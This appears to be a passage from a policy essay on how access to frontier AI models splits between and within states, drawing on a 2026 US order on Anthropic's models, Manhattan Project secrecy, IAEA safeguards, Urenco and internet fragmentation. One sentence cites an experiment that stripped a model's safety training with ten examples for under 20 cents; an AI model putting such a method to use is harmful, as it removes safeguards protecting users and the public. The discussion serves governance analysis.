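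In September the dispute moved from customers to safety testers. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model and said the model was available only to certain American organisations. The break was partial, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

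On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test leading models before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters report, called this an American reversal, but the White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain, which had asked for exceptions in both disputes, now had access that Washington could withdraw again.

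### Coupled splits

The June order also divided Anthropic's staff. Axios reported that it affected the company immediately because many of its foreign-born workers needed the models. We can use the term "coupled split" for a single act that cuts ties both between countries and between colleagues in one country's programme.

The order was a split between states, but it also divided the programme. People who had built a model together could no longer all work on it, much as if the government had put it in a secrecy compartment. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

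The size of the internal split depends on how many employees are foreign persons. Public figures give only a rough idea, and the two here cover broader workforces than those of frontier laboratories. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that people on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3 per cent of the American AI workforce, which excludes foreigners on other visas. Lawfare puts the foreign-born share of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley at about 70 per cent, but many of these workers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order would not have covered.

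Even a short order can affect hiring. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that researchers who expect restrictions in American laboratories will go elsewhere, and that China is the main alternative. If they do, the division inside laboratories will also split research knowledge further between states.

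A split within a state can also lead to a split between states, as when secret defence work divides a laboratory's staff by citizenship. In June the split between states led to the one within the state, but a single letter started both, so the question of which came first has no useful answer here.

For Mythos 5, the government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff four days before it lifted the remaining controls, which suggests that it found the internal division harder to justify or more expensive. After the exemption, a Canadian could use Mythos 5 at an approved American company but not at an unapproved one, so access depended on employer as well as nationality. Some American partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for access when the controls ended, so the export control had, in practice, also separated one group of Americans from another.

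### Two imaginary laboratories

If Lutnick had sent the same letter to a laboratory that could instantly verify every user's status, the laboratory would have kept serving Americans and permanent residents and cut off everyone else. This would have avoided the worldwide shutdown, but the order would still have divided the laboratory's staff, so verification does not remove the coupling.

If Anthropic could sort its users by nationality, the split might even spread to its customers. An American company with a team of several nationalities would have to give the model to some employees and keep it from others. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns multinational teams about this problem, and Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. In June, Anthropic could not sort its users, so everyone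 lost access and customers did not have to divide their staff.

A precise order might also last longer. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in part because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. The June order may also have been short because a technical failure cut off Americans as well. If they had kept their access, fewer voters and companies would have complained, and foreign customers would have had less help in Washington.

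No large developer seems close to matching this imaginary laboratory. Anthropic changed its privacy policy in the summer to allow checks of identity documents, and HSF Kramer presumed that the policy's reference to nationality was a response to the order. But a company spokesperson said the checks applied to a "small subset of users" flagged for possible violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that the changes cover consumer accounts, not business customers, whose employees would be the hardest to sort by nationality.

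If the laboratory employed no foreign persons, the order would cut off its foreign customers without dividing its staff, so the laboratory's own part of the American programme would stay whole. American customers would still lose access if the laboratory could not verify its users, but only for as long as the shutdown lasted. The order's domestic effects therefore depend on whom the laboratory employs and whether it can tell American customers from foreign ones.

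A real laboratory could reach that position by refusing to hire foreigners or by pushing out those it already employed. That would protect it from a coupled split on the day of an order, but only because it had already cut off its foreign researchers.

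## The nuclear precedent

The Manhattan Project had to decide whether foreigners could work on its most sensitive technology, much as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Between 1940 and 1946 the United States divided its nuclear research into compartments, cut off Britain, its closest ally, took it back as a partner and then cut it off again. Archives give dates for most of these steps, so their order is fairly clear. Whether that order is relevant to AI depends on how closely the two technologies resemble each other.

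### Secrecy before the Army

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Columbia University, started urging American, British and French colleagues to hold back papers on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, because he feared that Germany would use them to build a bomb. His first attempt failed, partly because he and the French group could not agree. By June 1940, however, an American committee was reviewing fission papers and sending the sensitive ones only to selected researchers.

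One of the withheld papers reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had read the American result. But the lack of articles in American journals also led a Soviet physicist to conclude that the subject had become secret.

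Also in June 1940, the government's uranium committee came under a new civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee, which required security clearances and strict compartmentalization of information. Its leaders seem to have wanted to convince the armed forces that university scientists could keep secrets. The Army took charge of the bomb project only in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from that September, enforced and extended rules that civilians had introduced.

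Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. His staff broke up blueprints so that nobody could work out what a plant was for, and spread orders for raw materials among many suppliers. They also limited what the project's main laboratories could tell each other. In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed that the two would exchange only information that helped both, only through named people, and would share nothing about production reactors, weapons or schedules.

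J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, won more freedom inside the laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a weekly colloquium that Groves disliked but eventually accepted on condition that technicians did not attend. Groves still forbade discussion of the other sites' production schedules, although Los Alamos needed them.

Szilard told the US Senate in December 1945 that dividing information into compartments had delayed the bomb by about 18 months. The Americans could have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, but the people with the two halves of the answer were in different compartments. British scientists, who had no such barriers, worked it out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard hated the system, and nobody can test his estimate. The Navy's work provides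 firmer evidence. It had its own method of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235. Groves knew about the Navy's pilot plant in December 1942, but his project did not adopt the method until 1944. Szilard said that even then, the method came to Oppenheimer's attention only because two scientists broke the rules.

Richard Feynman's account of a near-accident at Oak Ridge is less certain. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* cites a later account that the plant's staff already knew about the danger and that their original equipment would have been safe.

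### Britain cut off and readmitted

Britain was ahead at first. In the spring of 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. By July 1941 Britain's Maud committee had drafted a report on how to build one, and the British shared their findings with the Americans. President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and said he did not want to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

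A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the Americans were preparing to build full-size ones. This time Washington hesitated. Each government was less interested in a partnership when it thought it was ahead, which is a discouraging precedent for countries that hope to join an American AI programme.

The *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (15 December 1942), which Vannevar Bush signed for the committee overseeing the project, set out three options: stop all exchange with Britain, share everything, or share only what the British could use immediately. It recommended the third. Because Britain did not intend to build production plants during the war, it would learn nothing about the design of American plutonium plants. It would also learn nothing about work in the secret bomb laboratory. Exchange would continue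 without restriction only on gaseous diffusion, a uranium enrichment method that British firms were also developing.

This applied the need-to-know rule to a whole country. The committee expected secrecy to improve and thought the drawbacks would be tolerable. Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water or uranium ore, but losing the heavy water would only slow the programme. James Conant, Bush's deputy on the committee, had made much the same argument in a letter the day before. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, adds that Bush and Conant also suspected Britain of seeking a postwar commercial advantage.

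Roosevelt approved the restricted option, and most exchange stopped in January 1943. The National Counterintelligence Center notes that the Americans used their compartments as a convenient excuse for withholding information from the British. Rules for dividing work within the American programme therefore made it easier to cut off an ally. Churchill complained in a telegram of 16 February, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), that the US War Department was asking for British results while refusing to share any of its own.

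Churchill persuaded Roosevelt to reverse the decision to limit atomic cooperation with Britain. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which they signed on 19 August, neither country would use the bomb against the other, and neither would use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Britain also gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

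The agreement restored full exchange only between scientists working on the same parts of the research. For large plants, the committee would approve "ad hoc arrangements". Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, commented under Wellerstein's post that this wording let Groves keep withholding what he wanted. James Chadwick, the leading British scientist on the project, visited the plutonium plant at Hanford once, and Groves more or less excluded the Canadians from American information. But a British team of 19 worked at Los Alamos and made major contributions to the bomb.

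One of the 19 was Klaus Fuchs, who passed detailed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Conant had feared that a partnership would make secrets harder to keep, and Fuchs proved him right. However, Theodore Hall, an American scientist at Los Alamos, was also spying for Moscow, so a ban on foreigners would have stopped only Fuchs. Secrecy had limits throughout the project, with more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

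### The closure of 1946

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note saying that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan until both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt never told his officials about it. After he died in April 1945, they could not find an authenticated copy, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

In November 1945 Truman, Roosevelt's successor, signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. When the British asked for help with reactors to make plutonium, he replied that the phrase covered only basic science. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, records that Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that the Americans cooperated over uranium ore, where they gained most, but not over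 knowledge. In July 1946 the two governments agreed to divide new supplies of ore equally. On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most sharing of knowledge, but cooperation on ore continued because the United States still needed foreign supplies.

The Act created a category of "Restricted Data" covering nearly everything about atomic weapons, the production of bomb material and nuclear power. Such information was secret by law from the start, without any official having to classify it. Passing it on could carry the death penalty. An early draft would have left basic science open, but its supporters could not draw a workable line between science and technology. In February 1946, public news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened those who wanted tight control.

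Groves's compartmentalization had also extended to Congress, where only a few leaders knew about the bomb during the war. In 1947 the congressional committee on atomic energy still did not know that the United States had promised not to use the bomb without British consent. Lawmakers had therefore voted to shut out Britain without knowing what their own government had agreed with it. This secrecy within the United States helped cause its split with Britain.

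That same summer, the United States proposed the most ambitious joint programme of the period, the Baruch Plan. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. It would have put uranium mining, enrichment and other dangerous activities under an international authority, and the United States would have destroyed its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and it objected to losing its veto over punishments for violators. Under the American sequence, Moscow would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while Washington still had the only nuclear weapons. A UN commission endorsed the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further.

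Britain made contingency plans in September 1945 to produce plutonium, eleven months before the Atomic Energy Act, so the Act was not the only reason Britain built a bomb, but it removed the main alternative. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build the bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". The Soviet Union, whose programme had begun during the war, tested its first bomb in August 1949. Britain followed in October 1952.

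In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over the use of the bomb, along with much of its ore, in return for exchanges in nine technical areas. Britain still hoped for a joint weapons programme after the Soviet test, but Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended what little chance remained.

### Two kinds of arrangement in 1957 and 1958

Multinational arrangements returned once three countries had the bomb. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. In the same year six Western European countries signed the treaty creating Euratom, which took effect in 1958. Euratom had its own inspectors and formally owned its members' civilian enriched uranium and plutonium. It did not cover military programmes,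 and France, a founding member, tested a bomb in 1960.

The United States and Britain renewed their nuclear weapons partnership after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The launch made American officials feel vulnerable, and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, used the moment to ask Eisenhower to pool their efforts. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to allow the exchange of weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons, a condition only Britain met. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it still governs their cooperation.

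Britain therefore had to build its own bomb before the United States would share nuclear technology with it again. If the United States treated frontier AI the same way, a country's best way to join an American programme might be to develop a strong programme of its own.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Plant operators then record what enters and leaves, and periodically measure their whole stock. The books should balance:

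material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and finds 108 kg at the end. Two kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in pipes, or the measurements may be wrong.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also sets target times for detecting a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The targets are one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

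Accounting for plutonium becomes harder as plants grow. A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of about 80 kg. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss while raising false alarms only 5 per cent of the time, inspectors need the loss to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or 264 kg (33 significant quantities). If the plant balanced its accounts every month with the same relative error, the detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. Inspectors therefore add seals, cameras and surprise visits.

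The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the IAEA's intrusive inspections apply largely to regional powers and that no great power has accepted anything similar. An AI agency on the same pattern would inspect countries trying to catch up and exempt those with the most dangerous systems.

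Iraq exposed the main weakness of the system: routine inspections could not reveal material that a state had never declared. Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret enrichment programme that included electromagnetic machines like those at wartime Oak Ridge. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre that IAEA inspectors visited, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

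The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours if they are already on the site. They can also test dust wiped from surfaces, since microscopic particles may show that someone has enriched uranium there. The inspectors' task thus shifts from checking a declaration to looking for what it leaves out. But the protocol is voluntary, and some countries with nuclear plants have not accepted it.

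### Urenco and the machines nobody may open

Urenco is harder to classify because it is a joint programme that keeps secrets from some of its partners. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together for power stations. They used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier uranium atoms towards the wall. All three had run their own centrifuge programmes, which they had kept secret since about 1960. Urenco still operates, so it easily passes the strict test for a multinational arrangement.

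From 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for an Amsterdam engineering firm that served Urenco's Dutch partner. The firm had him translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge, and he spent time at the enrichment plant in Almelo. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who supplied the parts. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

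In a joint programme, one member's poor security can expose another's technology. Lax security at a Dutch subcontractor exposed German technology, and a failure of British vetting exposed American technology through Fuchs.

The theft did not break up Urenco, but it is a good reason for the partners to be strict about newcomers. They later agreed to supply centrifuges to plants in the United States and France on a "black box" basis, meaning that the operators may run the machines but may not open them or see how they work. In 2006 France's nuclear company, Areva, bought half of the firm that makes the centrifuges, but the governments' agreement still kept the design from the French.

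Under the black-box arrangement, the parties share equipment but not the knowledge behind it. This is not a split, because Urenco's owners never wanted to share the design. Allied governments with guaranteed hosted access to American AI models would be in much the same position as the operators of a Urenco plant in New Mexico, relying every day on technology they could not replace.

### Which outcome came first

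The order of events depends on whether a short break counts and on who has to belong to the joint arrangement.

| Version | Came first | Came second | Came third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Split within a state: American compartments, June 1940 | Split between states: the cut in exchange with Britain, January 1943 | Multinational arrangement: the Quebec Agreement, August 1943 |
| Strict | Split within a state: compartments that lasted throughout the war | Multinational arrangement: British scientists at Los Alamos, from late 1943 | Split between states: the Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
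| Strict, if the arrangement must include rivals | Split within a state: the same compartments | Split between states: the Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | Multinational arrangement: the IAEA, July 1957 |

Under the strict version, a split must last at least a year, so the 1943 cut, which lasted about seven months, does not count. The partnership with Britain therefore comes before the split with Britain. The Soviet Union is not a party to any split because it was never a partner in the bomb project and had no access to lose.

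The split within the state comes first in all three rows, but this result is weaker if private decisions count as well as official ones. The physicists who withheld papers from early 1940 cut foreign scientists off from American research a few months before the government introduced its compartments. They also cut off Americans who were not on the list, so this was closer to a coupled split.

The war also influenced the sequence. Britain and the United States had a common enemy, and each believed that Germany might be ahead. Their partnership ended less than a year after the war did. No comparable enemy now unites the countries that would have to run a joint AI programme, so the middle row is probably a poor guide. The bottom row fits the rivalry between the United States and China better, and it suggests that inspection among rivals comes late. But all of these rows describe one technology,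 and one case cannot establish a general rule.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the economy, and that nothing has yet produced an agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it is worth understanding why a policy that worked for uranium may fail for AI. How well the nuclear sequence serves as a forecast is a separate question, which depends on four features of the 1940s.

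Nuclear safeguards work because inspectors can weigh plutonium. AI software has no weight, but Belfield argues that training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that governments could monitor it. Regulators have used a threshold of 10^26 training calculations to identify the largest models, which serves a similar purpose to the "significant quantity" of 8 kg of plutonium. The 8 kg figure reflects physics and has lasted for decades, but Belfield expects the AI threshold to rise over time. It might instead have to fall if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less computing.

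Chips are also harder to find than uranium. They emit no radiation, as Hatz notes from earlier work, and a data centre that has housed them leaves no telltale dust for inspectors to collect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up. However, a study by Mauricio Baker in Hatz's review concludes that inspectors could reduce the difficulty to levels they have handled in nuclear arms control if they focus on chips and prepare their methods in advance.

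This seems possible for declared data centres. Undeclared ones would pose the same problem as Iraq did, but without the traces that help nuclear inspectors. Great powers would also resist inspection, especially of their cyber tools. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that listing a state's digital weapons can ruin them, whereas explosives still work after they have been counted.

Countability therefore affects only some multinational arrangements. An inspection regime for AI would be harder to build than the IAEA, which took more than a decade. An alliance like the one formed at Quebec does not depend on counting, because its members share a project and do not need to prove to one another what they have not done.

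The United States was the only country with the bomb for about four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. It had time to offer the Baruch Plan, see it fail and pass a secrecy law before any other country had a bomb. The American lead over China in AI models is only a few months. An offer to give up that lead in exchange for international control would be worth much less, and it could be obsolete before diplomats finished drafting it.

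The shorter lead makes a bargain like Baruch's less attractive to the leader's rivals, who expect to catch up anyway. But according to one study in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. If the United States and China were equally able to harm each other with AI, they might reach that point faster than Washington and Moscow did.

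The American monopoly also depended more on factories than on secrets. Brown describes officials in the 1940s who believed that their country alone knew how to make the bomb, and others who understood that only technical and industrial barriers protected the monopoly. For AI the equivalent barrier is the supply of advanced chips, where the United States and its partners lead by several years rather than several months, so the nuclear comparison fits chips better than models.

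**State ownership.** By the end of 1942 the US government controlled almost every part of the bomb project. It paid the contractors, planned to cover them against damage claims and took the rights to their scientists' inventions. Bush's committee expected the whole programme to cost about $400 million. The government could cut off Britain by changing its own instructions, without any company losing a customer.

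AI laboratories are private and sell to foreigners. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models drew customer complaints and a lawsuit, and the government dropped the order within three weeks. Private ownership probably makes splits between states easier to undo. It also weakens the argument that a split within the state must come first, because AI research did not begin inside a secret government programme that officials could divide as they liked.

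However, secrecy rules can also cover private companies. The Atomic Energy Act covered information on nuclear technology regardless of who produced it, and wartime security rules had already bound many employees of private firms and universities. Congress would need to pass a similar law for AI to make the whole field secret, and the main proposals before it in December 2026 do not go that far.

**Weights that can be copied.** Nothing in nuclear technology is like a file of model weights, which a thief can copy without the owner losing anything. Khan's drawings come closest, but Pakistan still needed years of work and parts from foreign suppliers before its centrifuges produced bomb material, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. Gomes adds that people can run the smaller published models on ordinary computers, and cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training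 with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

National restrictions are unlikely to contain models that developers have already published, but the ease of copying makes early secrecy about unpublished ones more attractive. A rival that obtains a bomb design still needs years to use it, but may be able to use a frontier model's weights within days. That strengthens the case for expecting information to be compartmentalised inside the leading AI laboratories before any agreement to share their work.

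An AI version of Urenco's black box is less secure than the original, because a customer with hosted access to a model can use distillation to build a competing one, whereas a plant operator can run a sealed centrifuge for decades without learning how to build one. A country that gives allies hosted access to its best models therefore has to control how they use the models as well as who can see inside them.

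## The internet precedent

The internet is a useful second test of which comes first, splits between states, splits within them, or joint programmes, because private firms built most of it for civilian use, as with AI. It grew in the open, as universities and companies in many countries joined a single network, and governments then tried to close parts of it. The atomic bomb project, by contrast, was secret from the start, and governments later chose which parts of it to share.

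### What everyone on the internet shares

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address so that other devices can send it data. People remember names better than numbers, so a worldwide directory called the domain name system (DNS) matches names such as example.org to addresses. A computer looking up example.org first contacts one of the root servers at the top of the directory to find the list of .org names, then looks up the address in that list.

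The data then crosses separately run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. This process is called routing, and no single organisation is in charge of it.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in California in September 1998, coordinates the internet's names and numbers. It maintains the root zone, a short public file that lists who runs each top-level domain, such as .org or .ru. It also gives large blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which distribute them to networks in their part of the world. RIPE NCC in Amsterdam, for example, covers Europe and the Middle East. Neither ICANN nor the registries carry ordinary internet traffic. In most countries no law requires network operators to use their lists, but they do because everyone else does.

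ICANN fits the definition of a multinational arrangement only loosely, because its members are not states. Companies, engineers and user groups from many countries help make its policies, while governments advise its board through a committee.

### What governments can close

A government has little control over the shared directory but has power over the cables, companies and people on its own territory. It can block foreign websites, slow or stop traffic at the border, and make companies store data within the country.

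Drake and colleagues divide internet fragmentation into three types. Technical fragmentation means faults or incompatibilities in the infrastructure that stop devices from exchanging data. For example, a device with only an older IPv4 address cannot directly reach one with only a newer IPv6 address. Governmental fragmentation comes from state policies that prevent some uses of the internet. Commercial fragmentation comes from business practices with the same effect, such as a film service that blocks viewers in certain countries. They regard the technical cases mostly as fragmentation "of" the internet and the others mostly as fragmentation "on" it, meaning limits on what people can do with a network that still works. Of their 28 examples, 12 are technical, ten governmental and six commercial, but governments are responsible for five of the ten examples that Drake and colleagues single out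 for attention.

The internet scholar Milton Mueller considers "fragmentation" the wrong word for most of this (*Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, a summary of his 2017 book *Will the Internet Fragment?*). Networks have always been free to refuse each other's traffic, but they all use the same technical rules, and a country that adopted incompatible ones would lose contact with everyone else. Mueller therefore expected Iran, Russia and China to keep those rules in their attempts to build national internets. Hill's review of the book, *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, adds that the same effect has slowed the move to IPv6, since people gain little from switching to a system that few others use.

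Mueller argues that the real contest is over "alignment", his term for making a global network fit the borders of states. Governments do this when they filter content to suit local law, keep data and routing inside the country or favour domestic suppliers. He finds pressure for alignment in Germany, Brazil and the United States as well as in authoritarian states. A filter at the border still creates a split between states, but Mueller helps to locate that split in the upper layers, above the shared addresses and names.

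### China's filter and the vote in Dubai

China made its first full connection to the internet in 1994, through a 64-kilobit line from the American company Sprint, according to *Does the Great Firewall really isolate the Chinese?* (2013). In 1996 the government required all foreign traffic to pass through state-approved gateways and soon began to block foreign news sites. The filtering system that grew out of these controls became known as the Great Firewall.

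The firewall sends forged DNS answers, so that a computer looking up a banned site receives a wrong address. It also reads the site name that a browser usually sends unencrypted at the start of a connection and, if the name is on a blocklist, sends both computers a forged message to close the connection. It blocks some addresses outright. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers sent DNS queries to several million Chinese addresses and showed that the forged DNS answers also disrupted communication abroad. A national filter can therefore do some damage to the shared layer.

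In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, hosted governments in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. One dispute concerned a non-binding resolution on the internet that, according to the campaign group Access Now, ignored the bodies outside the ITU that already ran the network. At 1:30 a.m. the chair took "the temperature" of the room and declared the resolution approved, then explained the next day that this had not been a formal vote. Delegates later voted on countries' access to networks, and the attempt to reach consensus failed. IP-Watch (2012) reported that only 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed the treaty. The United States, the European Union and Japan did not sign, nor did Kenya, Costa Rica or Colombia.

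The number of signatures slightly overstates the division, because some governments only wanted to consult their capitals first, according to ITU's *How many countries signed the treaty on the spot in Dubai?* In 1988, though, 112 countries signed on the spot. The holdouts could keep to the old treaty, and traffic between the two groups continued. The governments disagreed about who should make the rules but did not cut any ties, so Dubai was not a split between states. It did, however, make a treaty replacing ICANN unlikely.

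### Data at home, and the end of American oversight

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American surveillance. Drake and colleagues report that many governments then discussed or pursued rules to keep data and communications inside their borders. Russia passed a law in 2014 that required companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia, and in November 2016 it blocked the professional network LinkedIn for failing to comply. China introduced data storage rules for operators of critical infrastructure in 2017. Such a data-localisation law is ordinary regulation for a company that builds a local data centre and keeps its customers, but Russia's law became a split for LinkedIn and its Russian users.

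The Snowden affair also made the American role in the domain name system harder to defend. Since ICANN's early days, a contract had given the US Commerce Department the final say over changes to the root zone. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, on condition that no government-led body took its place. Four state attorneys general sued to stop the transfer, but a judge refused to block it, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. Mueller cites the change as evidence that authority can pass from states to a transnational institution.

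ICANN nevertheless remains a Californian corporation under American law. In 2014 victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked a US court to make ICANN hand over Iran's .ir domain. An appeals court refused in August 2016 because the transfer would harm other people who relied on the domain, but did not rule out such seizures in principle.

Russia's "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, prepared for a much deeper break. It requires internet providers to install state-controlled filtering equipment, lets the regulator take over routing in an emergency, and provides for a national domain name system. The Contrarian's *What Happens When Every Nation Has Its Own AI?* (2026) describes it as a right to unplug from the global internet. The regulator's first prominent use of the equipment was to slow down Twitter in March 2021.

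### Ukraine's request

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to disconnect Russia's top-level domains and shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby (2022), refused in a letter of 2 March. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes his explanation that the organisation had "no sanction-levying authority" and that acting at one country's request against another would permanently damage trust in the system. RIPE NCC also declined to revoke Russian addresses.

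Domain Incite also suggested that Ukraine had overestimated what ICANN can do. Within weeks, the European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, Russia blocked Facebook and Twitter, and two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russian customers, but the .ru domain kept working throughout.

### Iran's two blackouts

The UN finished a 20-year review of its internet policy on 17 December 2025. In the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments reaffirmed that states, companies, engineers and civil society should govern the internet together. They made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting that cannot make rules, a permanent part of the UN, and stressed the importance of refraining from internet shutdowns. Space War reported that ICANN had warned about proposals to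 give governments more control. According to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, objections to several dozen paragraphs threatened the text until the Assembly's president intervened, and no country called for a vote.

Three weeks later, on 8 January 2026, Iran shut down almost all its international traffic during nationwide protests. It had filtered the internet since 2005, according to Deccan Herald's *Internet Controls*, and had cut off parts of the country during earlier protests. It had built a National Information Network, which can keep domestic banking and government services running without international connections. But in January cash machines and health systems failed, and domestic messaging apps failed for nearly a week, according to *The Sovereignty Paradox* (Esfandiari and Payande, 2026).

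Access returned in late January, but the government imposed a second blackout on 28 February, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The second blackout lasted 87 days. SBS (2026) quotes the monitoring group NetBlocks, which called Iran the first country to have had internet connectivity and then lost it "by reverting to a national network". On the day access began to return, traffic reached 40 per cent of its peak from earlier in the year.

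Cloudflare (2026), an American company that handles a large share of web traffic, found evidence that supports Mueller's view of the technical layer. Throughout both blackouts, Iranian networks kept announcing nearly all their IPv4 addresses, although their IPv6 announcements had almost disappeared. Iran had therefore stayed in the shared system and blocked traffic by other means, probably filters that let through only approved connections. A shopkeeper in Tehran still could not reach a foreign website for three months, so technical unity guarantees little to users if a state can block almost all traffic.

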